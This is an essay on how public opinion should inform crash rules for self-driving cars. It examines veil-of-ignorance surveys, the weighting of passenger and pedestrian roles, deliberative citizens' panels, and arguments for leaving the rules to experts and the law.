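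Suppose there are *m* passengers and *n* pedestrians. If the chooser is equally likely to be any of these people, the probability of being a passenger, *q*, is *m*/(*m* + *n*), so the chooser always sides with the larger group. With Huang and colleagues' one passenger and nine pedestrians, *q* is one tenth. If the chooser is equally likely to have either role, *q* is one half whatever the group sizes, and the chooser has no selfish reason to prefer either rule.

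A third possibility is to use people's real habits. Someone who rides a lot and rarely walks might be four times as likely to be in any given seat in a car as in any given place on the road, so *q* would be 4*m*/(4*m* + *n*).

| Odds the question assumes | One passenger, one pedestrian | One passenger, nine pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each person | *q* = 0.50: no preference | *q* = 0.10: protect the pedestrians |
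| Equal for each role | *q* = 0.50: no preference | *q* = 0.50: no preference |
| Four times higher for a seat in the car | *q* = 0.80: protect the passenger | *q* = 0.31: protect the pedestrians |

Equal odds for each role give more weight to each person in the smaller group. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, the chooser has a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 5% chance of being any particular pedestrian, so the passenger counts as much as all ten pedestrians together. The method still has a sensible purpose, which is to remove any selfish reason to prefer either rule. Any remaining preference must then come from something else, such as a belief that more lives matter more. Giving the chooser equal odds of being each person would build that belief into the question.

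In the one-against-one case, both methods give the chooser an even chance of dying under either rule, so the veil provides no guidance where the assigned role and other framing details can change the result most. It gives its clearest answers when one group is much larger, but majorities in every role already tend to agree in those cases.

Tossing a coin would also give the chooser an even chance in the one-against-one case, and unlike a fixed rule it would treat the passenger and pedestrian equally. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of the public about rationing care for newborns, an overwhelming majority sent a lifeboat to five people rather than one, rejecting the view of some philosophers that a coin toss should decide even then. Someone behind the veil, equally likely to be any of the six, would agree with the majority, because saving the five would give them a one in six chance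 of dying, compared with one in two for the coin toss.

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can still favour one of two individuals if that person has more to lose. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people who should get a scarce ventilator if they didn't know whether they were the younger or the older patient. In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, this shifted preferences towards the younger patient, and older participants went from opposing that policy to supporting it. The same reasoning applied to AVs would favour children over the elderly. Germany's ethics commission prohibits choosing victims by age, so even an impartial procedure can produce a rule that a legislator has reason to reject.

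Unequal danger can also determine which rule the chooser prefers. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability *s* and staying on course would kill the pedestrian with probability *t*. If *q* is the chooser's probability of being the passenger, the chooser compares *qs* with (1 − *q*)*t*. When *q* is one half, the better rule is the one with the lower chance of a death. If the car's body keeps *s* down to 10% while *t* is 60%, the chooser's own risk of death is 5% if the car swerves and 30% if it doesn't. A survey that makes death certain in both cases omits the difference in risk that would have settled the choice.

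### When people can spread the danger

Rawls's maximin rule also gives no basis for choosing between Huang and colleagues' two options, because the worst-off person dies under both. Testing the rule requires an option that improves the worst-off person's position. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues offered one in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2023), which used one passenger, three pedestrians and three manoeuvres, and gave each person's chance of survival.

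| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-first | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Save the most | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

The maximin option raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 38%, but saves 0.9 fewer lives on average. Bruno and colleagues describe its expected value as just below that of saving the most lives, but it is much closer to that of the passenger-first option.

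In the first study, 239 Italians answered three versions in a fixed order. In the first version, a "thick veil" based on Rawls, they saw the survival chances with no roles attached. In the second, a "thin veil" based on Harsanyi, they saw everyone's role except their own. In the third, they learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian whom the passenger-first option would almost certainly kill.

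| Information | Save the most | Maximin | Passenger-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No roles (thick veil) | 63.6% | 32.6% | 3.8% |
| Roles shown, own role hidden (thin veil) | 51.9% | 41.8% | 6.2% |
| Told they were the pedestrian | 72.3% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Told they were the passenger | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The team expected maximin to be more popular behind the thick veil, but found it was less popular. They suggest that attaching roles to the numbers made people more willing to share the risk.

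They then repeated the experiment with 76 people and varied the order. Maximin was the most common choice behind both veils, at 50.7% under the thick veil and 57.0% under the thin one, and the difference between the veils was no longer reliable. Some of these participants had already seen a version that revealed their role, so they may not have reasoned as if ignorant of it. But the second study was also smaller, its participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social networks, and they answered more dilemmas. The order probably mattered, but these studies can't show how much.

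The second study also showed that self-protective answers depend only partly on the name of the role. All participants in its unveiled version were pedestrians, but in half the dilemmas saving the most people meant their own death. They chose to save the most people about a quarter of the time in those dilemmas, compared with 64.5% when doing so would save them too. Survey designers who assign "the pedestrian's role" therefore also need to consider whether the pedestrian's position puts them in the group that would be saved.

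Bruno and colleagues' instructions, like those for the two-role wording, described even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. People could have read this as equal odds for each role or equal odds for each person, and the results give a clue to which reading they used. With equal odds for each role, the passenger-first option would give a selfish chooser the best chance of survival, about 66%, compared with 50% for saving the most. With equal odds for each person, the passenger-first option would give 50% and saving the most would give 74.5%.

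Only 6.2% chose the passenger-first option behind the thin veil, so few participants can have assumed equal odds for each role and chosen selfishly. Those who chose maximin weren't maximising their own chances either, because that option gave them roughly even odds of survival on both readings. They may have been unwilling to leave anyone with a 1% chance.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found a similar concern for the worst-off when they used a veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), they say one reason to ask about principles instead of individual cases is that the public can understand and examine a principle more easily than a large dataset of choices. The Moral Machine is one such dataset.

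Participants in the DeepMind studies did a harvesting task in which some positions promised much smaller harvests than others. They chose whether an AI system should help the worst-off or maximise the total benefit, as PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes. In all five studies, people who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off. The researchers noted in Nautilus that Rawls had expected this.

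The veil therefore made people more likely to favour the greatest total benefit in Huang and colleagues' experiments and the worst-off in Weidinger's. The available options probably explain much of the difference. Harvests can vary in size, so people could give up some of the total to avoid a very poor result for themselves or someone else. The crash in Huang and colleagues' experiments allowed no such compromise. The two sets of experiments differed in many other ways, but Bruno and colleagues' participants also often chose to share the danger when they could.

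A survey that hides the respondent's role can still offer a biased list of answers. Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine, in *Life and death decisions*, also applies here. Real crash rules mostly distribute chances of injury, so a survey that offers only a choice between two sets of certain deaths may exaggerate how many people want to minimise total deaths.

### Asking from every side

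Researchers can ask the same question from every side instead of looking for a single neutral wording. They randomly assign equal numbers of people to each role, keep the scene and options the same, and report the results for each role separately. Mayer and colleagues compared passengers, pedestrians and observers in this way. The method shows how large self-protective bias is and whether it affects the result, though it doesn't remove the bias.

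If most people in every role prefer the same rule, nobody needs to decide how much each role should count, because any weighted average of the roles' support for that rule will also be above 50%.

When they do disagree, even a simple average is a choice of weights. Among Bruno and colleagues' first group, 27.5% of those in the passenger's role and 72.3% of those in the pedestrian's role wanted to save the most people. The overall result depends on how a researcher combines these figures:

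| Weighting | Passenger's role | Pedestrian's role | Overall support for saving the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each role | 50% | 50% | 49.9% |
| By number of people at risk | 25% | 75% | 61.1% |
| By time, for someone who rides four hours for every hour walked | 80% | 20% | 36.5% |

The second row assumes that all three pedestrians would answer alike, although one of them would survive under every option. Even so, the same answers can produce a clear majority, an almost exact tie or a clear minority, depending on the weighting. The weight on the passenger's role is equivalent to *q* behind the veil. Weighting by role matches Martin, Kusev and van Schaik's even odds, and weighting by people at risk matches Huang and colleagues' odds.

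A report could make this choice visible by stating the weight at which the majority changes. Suppose a share *P* of people in the passenger's role and a larger share *D* in the pedestrian's role support a rule. Overall support falls below half once the passenger's role has a weight above (*D* − 0.5)/(*D* − *P*), which here is 0.497. Readers should conclude that the rule has majority support only if they think the passenger's role deserves less weight than this.

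If researchers pool equal numbers of passengers, pedestrians and observers, a third of the answers come from observers, who have nothing at stake in the scenario. Some people may think observers deserve more weight than that because they are impartial, and others may think they should have no say in a danger they don't share. Researchers can leave that judgement to readers by reporting the observers' answers separately.

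Researchers could also ask each person to answer both as a passenger and as a pedestrian, then count those who give the same answer twice, to identify people who accept a rule even when they would die under it. The order should be random, because the first role may influence the second answer, and participants may guess the purpose of the study. Researchers could avoid both problems by comparing the roles using only each person's first answer. To detect a difference of ten percentage points reliably, a survey would need about 400 first answers from each role.

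When the choice is between one passenger and one pedestrian, weighting by role and weighting by person give the same result, so an equal average is easiest to defend in that case. In Frank and colleagues' first study, average support for sacrificing the pedestrian would then be 27.6%. But 73.3% of Zackova and Romportl's respondents in the passenger's role chose to sacrifice the man on the mountain road, so a survey also needs to vary the scene, including whether the pedestrian seems to be at fault.

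## The case for deliberation instead of a one-off survey

A balanced survey can show where people in different roles disagree, but it doesn't help them resolve the disagreement. Respondents never hear from anyone who answered differently, and they seldom learn how crashes happen. Supporters of deliberative methods want citizens to study and discuss the question together before they judge it.

Psychologists often use "deliberate" for something else, a judgement that one person makes slowly and alone, as in the experiments on time pressure.

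### Whether discussion removes framing effects

The American political scientist James Druckman ran two of the best-known experiments on this question. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), he and Kjersten Nelson gave people one of two versions of a newspaper-style article about a proposal to limit election campaign spending. One version emphasised free speech and the other the influence of special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without talking to anyone. Others first discussed the proposal in small groups, some made up of people who had read the same version and some that mixed readers of both.

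Among people who didn't discuss the proposal, those who had read about special interests supported it more. The gap was the same among people who talked only with others who had read the same article, but it disappeared in the mixed groups.

In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman examined problems in which only the wording differs. In one, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. The first will save 200 of them for certain, and the second has a one in three chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% chose the certain programme when they read that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% did when they read that 400 would die.

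Druckman compared people who answered such problems alone with people who discussed them in same-wording or mixed-wording groups. He also showed some people the opposite wording without any discussion. The wording strongly affected people who saw one version and answered alone. Discussion in mixed-wording groups greatly reduced the effect and often removed it, while discussion in same-wording groups did so less reliably.

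Mixed groups matter because people who have read the same wording tend to think of the same considerations and mostly repeat them to one another. Random assignment doesn't guarantee a mixture. If organisers hand out two wordings at random at tables of four, everyone at one table in eight, on average, will get the same wording.

One limit on what these results imply for crash rules is that seeing the opposite wording also worked without discussion. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning that there is another side, which a survey could show people far more cheaply.

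The second is that being a passenger instead of a pedestrian is more than a change of wording. Someone who realises that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome has a reason to stop treating them differently, but a person imagining themselves in the car can understand the pedestrian's position and still prefer to live. In Frank and colleagues' laboratory study, everyone answered in every role, and the role still had a large effect on their answers. Discussion might reduce that effect more than switching roles did, because participants would have to justify their answers to people on the other side. Druckman's experiments can't show that it would.

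Later research supports the emphasis on mixed groups. Samara Klar found in *Partisanship in a Social Setting* (2014) that discussion among people from one party strengthened partisan thinking, while discussion in mixed groups weakened it. However, a group's agreed answer may differ from what its members believe, even after they have heard all the arguments. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had groups of four or five judge moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The groups were more willing to accept harming someone for the greater good than their members were in private, both before and after the discussion.

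A direct test for crash rules would randomly assign people the role of passenger or pedestrian, then have them answer alone, after a discussion with others in the same role, or after a discussion with people in both roles. It would need a large sample, because people who have talked to one another no longer give independent answers. If the correlation between answers at a table of eight were 0.1, each answer would carry 1/(1 + 7 × 0.1) as much information as an independent one. An ordinary survey needs 400 people per role to detect a ten-point gap, so this test would need 680 per role for each kind of discussion.

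### How a panel on crash rules would work

Suppose a transport ministry wants advice from 120 people, seated at 15 tables of eight. The process could have seven steps.

1. **Selection.** The ministry sends invitations to random addresses and offers to pay people for their time. From those who accept, it draws a panel that matches the population in age, sex, region and how people travel, including people who never drive and people who use wheelchairs.
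2. **A first private answer.** Before reading anything, panel members answer questions about crash rules in a randomly assigned role. A similar group of people who won't attend answers the same questions, so that the ministry can later separate the effect of the panel from changes in the news.
3. **A briefing that both sides accept.** Carmakers and groups representing pedestrians draft it together. It covers how often such crashes might happen, what a car's sensors can detect and how likely each person is to be injured, along with the best case for each rule. Where the drafters can't agree, it gives both versions.
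4. **Discussion in mixed groups.** Each table has equal numbers of people from each assigned role, and a mixture of drivers and non-drivers. Halfway through, members exchange roles. A facilitator makes sure that quieter people speak and that nobody skips the hard cases.
5. **Questions to specialists.** Each table chooses questions for engineers and road-safety researchers. Members can challenge the dilemma itself, for instance by asking why the car wasn't going more slowly.
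6. **A private vote.** Members vote alone and say how confident they are. The options include treating everyone alike and rejecting all the proposed rules.
7. **Published reasons.** The ministry publishes the votes by role and travel habits, the reasons on each side and a statement from anyone who dissents. It then replies in writing, explaining which recommendations it will follow.

Random seating would undermine the fourth step. About 23.5% of English households have no car. If the same share of panel members came from such households, about 12% of randomly filled tables of eight would have no one from a household without a car, and another 29% would have only one, who would have to speak for everyone who gets around on foot or by bus.

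The private vote guards against the difference between group and individual answers that Keshmirian and colleagues found. It also reveals opinions that people don't express aloud. McCool (2019) reported in *CAV public acceptability dialogue* that participants in a British public dialogue on self-driving vehicles talked mostly about their concerns but were relatively positive when they voted on keypads. The discussions alone would have made them seem more hostile than they were.

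### What people discussed when they had the chance

Several organisations have held long public discussions about self-driving vehicles, though none focused on crash rules. In January 2018, the French organisation Missions Publiques brought together 361 people in five regions for a day. According to Missions Publiques' *Moving on* (2019), 70% of them knew little or nothing about self-driving vehicles. They received a magazine a few days beforehand, watched a video before each session and answered nearly 50 questions. The listed themes included everyday benefits, personal data, mobility for all and flying taxis, but not crash dilemmas.

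Missions Publiques repeated the exercise in 2019 with nearly 700 people in Europe, North America and Singapore. According to its *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles*, the organisers kept experts out of the debates so that participants could talk without fear of being judged. Wiatrak and Mathieu (2019) report that the project had by then involved more than 1,200 people from 24 cities and territories.

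The British government, by contrast, included specialists in its public workshops. Between October and December 2018, 158 people in five places attended at least two of three workshops, which lasted an evening, a full day and a half-day. Organisers set quotas for how often people drove and whether they owned a car, and advertised the subject only as "The future of transport" to avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts. The group that checked the materials included Ford, a self-driving software company, the motor industry's trade body, a walking and cycling charity and the road-safety charity Brake.

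Some of these participants brought up crash dilemmas themselves. One person in Leeds had seen a television programme about them and asked, "who would you choose, an old person or a child?" McCool reports that the groups didn't discuss the dilemmas at length, and that many participants disliked the idea of programming cars to put some lives before others. Bigman and Gray found a similar preference for equal treatment once they offered it as an option.

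The participants had much more to say about who would be responsible for a crash. They wanted close regulation of manufacturers and programmers, and many liked the idea of a "black box" to record what the car had done. When they voted on their concerns, equipment failure and cars that fail to react to the unexpected were consistently near the top. The organisers had planned other activities and left little time for dilemmas, so the participants may still have cared about them. But a survey that starts with two possible victims gives people no chance to raise concerns about responsibility or equipment failure.

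British officials have continued to use the method. In 2021, the government published deliberative research with 207 adults on self-driving vehicles and other new forms of transport, as reported in CIHT's *DfT and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles publish the Future* (2021). The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) came closer to the question of crash rules. Researchers asked 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk what "careful and competent" driving should mean. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles in Great Britain must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

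Drivers in Leicester said a self-driving car would need to be able to "manage moral decisions", but they did not settle which decisions it should make. When the researchers presented a road incident, participants rarely excused it and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. In effect, they rejected the usual dilemma's premise that the crash is unavoidable.

Survey respondents who say the car should have avoided the dilemma could be failing to take a hard case seriously, since some crashes are unavoidable by the time the car detects the danger. Their answer could also be sensible, because the car's speed and position a few seconds earlier often determine whether there is a dilemma. A panel could distinguish these possibilities by asking members first how cautiously a car should drive, then which risks it may impose if caution has failed.

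Cass, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles A Multi-Method Study*, likewise found that the British public's priorities for these vehicles differ from those of policymakers and developers. That is a good reason to let citizens help set the agenda. But if a ministry must choose a crash rule, someone still has to bring the discussion back to that rule. In Maryland, researchers led by Lee Daugherty Biddison held community forums on who should get a ventilator if a disaster left too few, so members of the public can discuss rules about whom to save when organisers ask them to.

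### Testing opinions against ethical theory

Discussion lets people challenge each other's opinions, but it may not correct a prejudice that a whole society shares. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice and Controversial Novel Technologies* (2021), the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose testing public opinion against ethical theory before using it in policy. Their main example is the Moral Machine.

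The name comes from John Rawls, who used "reflective equilibrium" for a way of reasoning about ethics. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. When some of these conflict, they revise whichever principle or judgement seems less secure, until they all fit together. Savulescu and colleagues do this with the public's judgements instead of one person's.

Survey results are therefore only the starting point. Policymakers look for coherence between what people say, how they behave and what competing ethical principles support. They can disregard a preference that reflects prejudice or that no plausible principle supports. Public opinion matters little when the main ethical theories agree, but it should count for much more when reasonable people disagree because good principles conflict.

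The Moral Machine's results show how such a test could work. Players tended to spare people of higher social status, for example executives over homeless people. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally and deontologists stress equal respect for persons, so both would object to a car that used status to decide whom to spare. A legislator could therefore ignore this preference, however many people shared it. The preference for saving more lives is much stronger. Utilitarians endorse it, and many of their opponents accept it when the car would otherwise have to choose between strangers with equal claims.

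The preference for pedestrians over passengers is harder to classify. Kauppinen defends it on the principle that people who create a danger should bear more of it, but others contest that principle. This looks like the kind of reasonable disagreement in which Savulescu and colleagues would give public opinion more weight, but this is also where opinion depends most on the role researchers assign to respondents. The Moral Machine's slight preference for pedestrians can't settle the disagreement. The test strengthens the case for a better measure of public opinion but doesn't provide one.

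A citizens' panel could provide that measure. Panel deliberation and expert ethical analysis are compatible because panel members could read the main ethical arguments in their briefing, and ethicists could check the recommendations afterwards for contradictions and prejudice. But if ethicists first choose which theories count and then discard any public preferences that conflict with them, the public has a say only when the experts permit it. One safeguard would be to publish every rejected preference with the reason, and let the panel reply before the ministry decides.

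### The briefing is also a frame

Critics can object that deliberation replaces a one-sentence frame with a much longer one, since the organisers of a workshop choose the facts, the speakers and the order in which they appear. Participants may take in new information and still not be better informed.

The British workshops in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell the difference. The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for AVs rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Much of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45% to 17%. The researchers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, and according to the Department for Transport report, support grew once people understood this. Participants may simply have learned what the benchmark meant, but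 the graph also presented it as a "golden standard". There was no comparison group that saw a different explanation.

Balanced statistics didn't always change participants' minds either, and can leave people disagreeing as much as before. Participants who already thought most drivers were careful tended to find the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who disagreed about drivers thought the same number was high. A few people in rural Norfolk did change their answer after seeing the figures.

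A long deliberation can also leave an assumption unexamined. In the 2018 dialogue, participants assumed that self-driving vehicles must have an internet connection, and worried about what would happen where the signal was poor. McCool acknowledges that the dialogue's focus on "connected" vehicles probably gave them this idea, and that nobody confirmed or corrected it. A briefing that always described crashes as a choice between a passenger and a pedestrian could leave participants with a similar unexamined assumption.

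Whoever commissions the panel also has a say in what it doesn't discuss. The organisers of that dialogue planned to ask about the government's role in developing and deploying the technology, but after talking to officials they gave this lower priority to make time for shared vehicles. The French debates had funding or other support from companies including Airbus, Allianz and the transport operator Keolis. None of this proves that anyone manipulated the results, but a carmaker or ministry that favoured a particular crash rule would have similar opportunities to influence a panel.

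Defenders of deliberation can rightly reply that surveys are framed too, and that respondents can't question the frame, whereas panel members can ask for another speaker or object to a false choice. But panel members can object only to what they notice, and nobody in 2018 seems to have noticed the assumption about connections.

A better safeguard is to vary the briefing, as researchers vary the wording of a survey. The ministry could give half the tables a briefing that starts with the danger to pedestrians and the other tables one that starts with the danger to passengers. If 62% of one group and 60% of the other then support a rule, the order of the briefing probably isn't responsible for that support. If the figures are 70% and 45%, the ministry should not announce that an informed public supports the rule, even though the average is above half.

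Specialists need similar checks. In 2018, participants who talked to experts about insurance and liability became less worried about those issues, while those who did not have the chance stayed concerned. The experts may have cleared up a misunderstanding or merely sounded reassuring. Including two specialists with opposing views in each session would make the second explanation less likely, provided they really disagree and the organisers don't give a fringe view equal time.

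### When discussion makes people more extreme

When like-minded people discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with, which psychologists call group polarisation. It has two main explanations. If six people at a table of eight lean towards protecting passengers, the group will probably hear more arguments for that side. People also want the others at the table to approve of them, so they may move towards what seems to be the popular view.

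*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports an experiment in which David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even when members gave their opinions privately afterwards. So a secret ballot can't undo the effects of an unbalanced discussion, although it can protect people from pressure while they vote.

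Mixed groups with a balanced briefing can have the opposite effect. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. The Colorado groups had neither mixed opinions nor an elaborate briefing, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

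For crash rules, the relevant division may be between drivers and non-drivers. The 2026 workshops put them in separate rooms. Most drivers thought most people on the road were careful and competent, but no non-driver in Leicester did, and the two groups still differed at the end. Druckman's results suggest that mixing them might have narrowed the gap, although the experience of being a pedestrian is harder to pass on than a sentence from a newspaper article.

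Separating the groups also has an advantage, because people who feel unsafe around cars may speak more openly when they aren't a minority at a table of motorists. A panel could start with separate groups, have each write down its main concerns and then mix them for the rest of the process. The non-drivers would then join the mixed groups with a prepared case that the drivers would have to answer.

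People with different views don't always discuss their disagreements when they meet. The political scientist Brian Adams studied eight American public forums and found that participants often dropped a disagreement quickly and changed the subject. When they did pursue one, the conversation often lacked clarity. A group considering crash rules could easily agree that cars should brake sooner and never discuss what a car should do when braking isn't enough. Facilitators would need to set aside time for that case and ask each side to state the other's argument before replying.

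### Cost, authority and lasting disagreement

Panels take much more of people's time and more organising than surveys do, so a ministry couldn't convene one for every software update. A panel of 120 people who each attend for two and a half seven-hour days takes 2,100 hours of their time in total. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people takes about 167 hours in total and needs no rooms, facilitators or travel.

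Role-balanced surveys already show large majorities in every role for protecting ten people over one, so a deliberative panel on that question would add little. A panel would be more useful on questions where the answer changes with the role, such as one passenger against one pedestrian, or on issues where surveys have mostly asked the wrong question, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to reduce a larger risk to pedestrians. One panel on these issues could guide rules that apply to millions of vehicles for years.

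A harder objection is that nobody elected the panel. Like survey respondents, its 120 members cannot consent for other people, and they are too few to measure opinion precisely. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points if their answers were independent, and about twelve with the correlation assumed earlier. McCool rightly describes the findings of the 2018 dialogue as illustrative and not statistically representative.

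A citizens' panel can influence a decision even if it has no authority to make it. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to reflect the population and an appointed chair, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66.4% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system in 2004, but the 57.7% who supported it in the referendum fell short of the 60% required. A panel on crash rules could similarly advise a legislature, which would be free to reject the recommendation as long as it explained why.

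Panel members also become less typical of the public as they learn. After two days with engineers, they might accept a rule that would alarm someone who had read only a headline about it. This helps a legislator who wants to know what people would think with good information, but it makes the panel a worse guide to whether riders will use the cars, because customers won't have attended it.

Organisers should not expect unanimity either. People can understand each other and still disagree about whether a passenger who chose to ride should bear more of the danger. Pressing them to agree would encourage dissenters to keep quiet, and the ministry would lose the information it most needs. If the panel remained evenly divided on the one-against-one case, the ministry could ask which rule members on both sides could accept, even if it was nobody's first choice. Some might settle for a car that brakes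 as hard as it can and stays in its lane, and others for a random choice.

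## The case for leaving the rule to experts and the law

When a citizens' panel stays divided, the decision goes back to the ministry, and some critics think the ministry should never have asked the public. They argue that a preference about who should die is not a good reason for a crash rule, whatever role people are asked to take, however the question is worded and however much they discuss it. They want specialists to work out the rule and legislators to enact it within limits that no majority can remove.

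### From a preference to a permission

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's authors:

1. Researchers find out what the public would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. They use the result to claim popular acceptance, and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. They presume that citizens' agreement makes the preferred outcomes morally acceptable.
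4. Manufacturers then have permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those deaths would save the vehicle and its occupants.

Harris thinks the argument fails at every step. This version of the argument is harsher than what Awad and colleagues wrote, since they warned policymakers against treating their data as final. But the third step is still a weakness in any attempt to base a crash rule on opinion alone. A legislator who learns that 70% of people would let a car kill a pedestrian to save its passenger still doesn't know whether those people are right.

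Jaques (2019) notes in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that democracies already act on this distinction. The US Constitution protects minorities from majorities because a majority's preference is an unreliable guide to what the state should do. Such protection might matter for crash rules, since Moral Machine players tended to spare executives over homeless people.

The game itself may have produced much of that result. Jaques argues that it invited players to express their biases by giving them little else to base their choices on. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that the share of Bigman and Gray's participants who saved the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once they could choose equal treatment. The public may therefore be less prejudiced than the Moral Machine suggests. Even so, a homeless person's protection shouldn't depend on whether a survey offers that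 choice.

Basing the rule on how people drive would be no safer than basing it on their survey answers. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) cites evidence that human drivers yield to pedestrians differently depending on age, race and income. A car trained on their behaviour could learn to do the same.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose limiting the role of public opinion by using human rights to settle moral disagreements, in a 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars that Hölzer reviews. For example, survey results differ on whether cars should favour the young, and so do moral theories. Kantians reject any distinction based on personal features, while a utilitarian might save the person with more years to live. Paulo and Kirchmair settle the question by the right to equality, which favours ignoring age.

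Hölzer objects that rights can rule out unacceptable policies without identifying a single correct one. For example, a passenger and a pedestrian have the same right to life, and neither is asking for special treatment because of who they are. A ban on discrimination would stop a car from choosing between them by age, but it wouldn't determine which of them the car should protect.

Hölzer also questions a widely accepted result. Paulo and colleagues reported that 82% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. In Hölzer's reading of the study's supplementary data, 81.6% preferred equal treatment and 17.9% preferred to save more lives. He calls for clarification, and until someone provides it, the 82% figure is poor support for a rule that minimises deaths. Bruno and colleagues' participants often chose to save the most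 people even when they had a third option, but that option spread the danger and didn't let them refuse to choose.

### A rule for every car at once

Jaques's main objection would apply even if the public had no prejudices. She writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Survey respondents say what one car should do in a single crash, but a manufacturer sets a rule that thousands of cars will follow every time. A choice that seems reasonable for one crash may have unacceptable effects when every car follows it.

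Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where cars always swerve away from children, even towards the elderly. Children run about safely, but old people are almost certain to be run over, so they lose access to public places. If cars always avoided people in the road, even by mounting the pavement, pedestrians would be safer in the road than on the pavement. A rule that gave jaywalkers less protection would in effect punish a minor offence with death.

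These examples exaggerate how often such choices would arise. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes over 271.3 million miles, so a rule for emergencies would be unlikely to keep old people out of car parks. But the objection still holds, because a state that approved the rule would be telling older citizens that their lives count for less, even if none of them ever died because of it.

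Experts don't all agree about jaywalkers, though, so leaving the rule to them still requires someone to choose among them. Hölzer thinks it is ethically questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those whose unlawful behaviour caused the danger. The public is divided too. According to Hölzer, 53.1% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to spare those who had obeyed the rules, even when they could choose equal treatment. Jaques and Hölzer could both accept a car that brakes for a jaywalker and doesn't swerve into anyone else, but for different reasons.

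Himmelreich explains why this disagreement matters by distinguishing moral philosophy, which concerns how an individual should act, from political philosophy, which concerns how people who disagree can live under shared rules. One person can reach a moral verdict on a trolley case alone, but people with different verdicts have to be able to accept the same crash rule, which he suggests will take some kind of compromise.

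French critics have made related arguments. In *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique* ("Self-driving cars, moral dilemmas and the eclipse of the political"), Ladd (2021) argues that Foot used the trolley case to raise questions about ethical consistency and the analysis of action, and never conceived it as a moral dilemma in the strict sense. He says experimental philosophers and the general media have neglected those questions. Etienne, in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, warns that theories of computational social choice, which use algorithms to combine many people's preferences into one decision, are a great danger to democracies.

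A formula fitted to millions of survey responses lacks the safeguards of a legislature, where someone has to defend the rule in public, opponents can propose amendments, and voters can remove the people responsible. This is a reason not to substitute survey results for politics, but legislators can still read them before a debate.

Jaques doesn't want to exclude the public either. She ends by asking whether someone could build a game as entertaining as the Moral Machine but about the larger question of what kind of world each rule would create. Its players might decide whether cars may ever mount a pavement, or whether a city should improve its crossings before it lets AVs in. She therefore objects to a particular kind of question, and asking better ones would resolve much of her objection.

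### Whether the choice ever arises

Engineers have another reason to disregard the surveys. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) reported that developers were teaching AVs to avoid harm entirely and warned that coverage of the dilemmas might be adding to public distrust. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, said in August 2026 that the dilemma is a myth because a self-driving car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident.

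Stopping distances show that this claim is too strong. A car travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 15 metres. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, the car will still be travelling at about 38 km/h when it reaches the child.

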